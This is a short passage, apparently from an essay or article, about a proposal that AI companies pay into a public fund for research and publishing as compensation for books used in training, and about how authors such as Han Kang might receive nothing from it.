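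For models already trained, he proposes that AI companies pay into a public fund to support new research and publishing. The fund would avoid both problems that defeated the textbook scheme, since nobody would have to trace books or find authors. But Han Kang and the other writers whose books the companies used might receive nothing from it.
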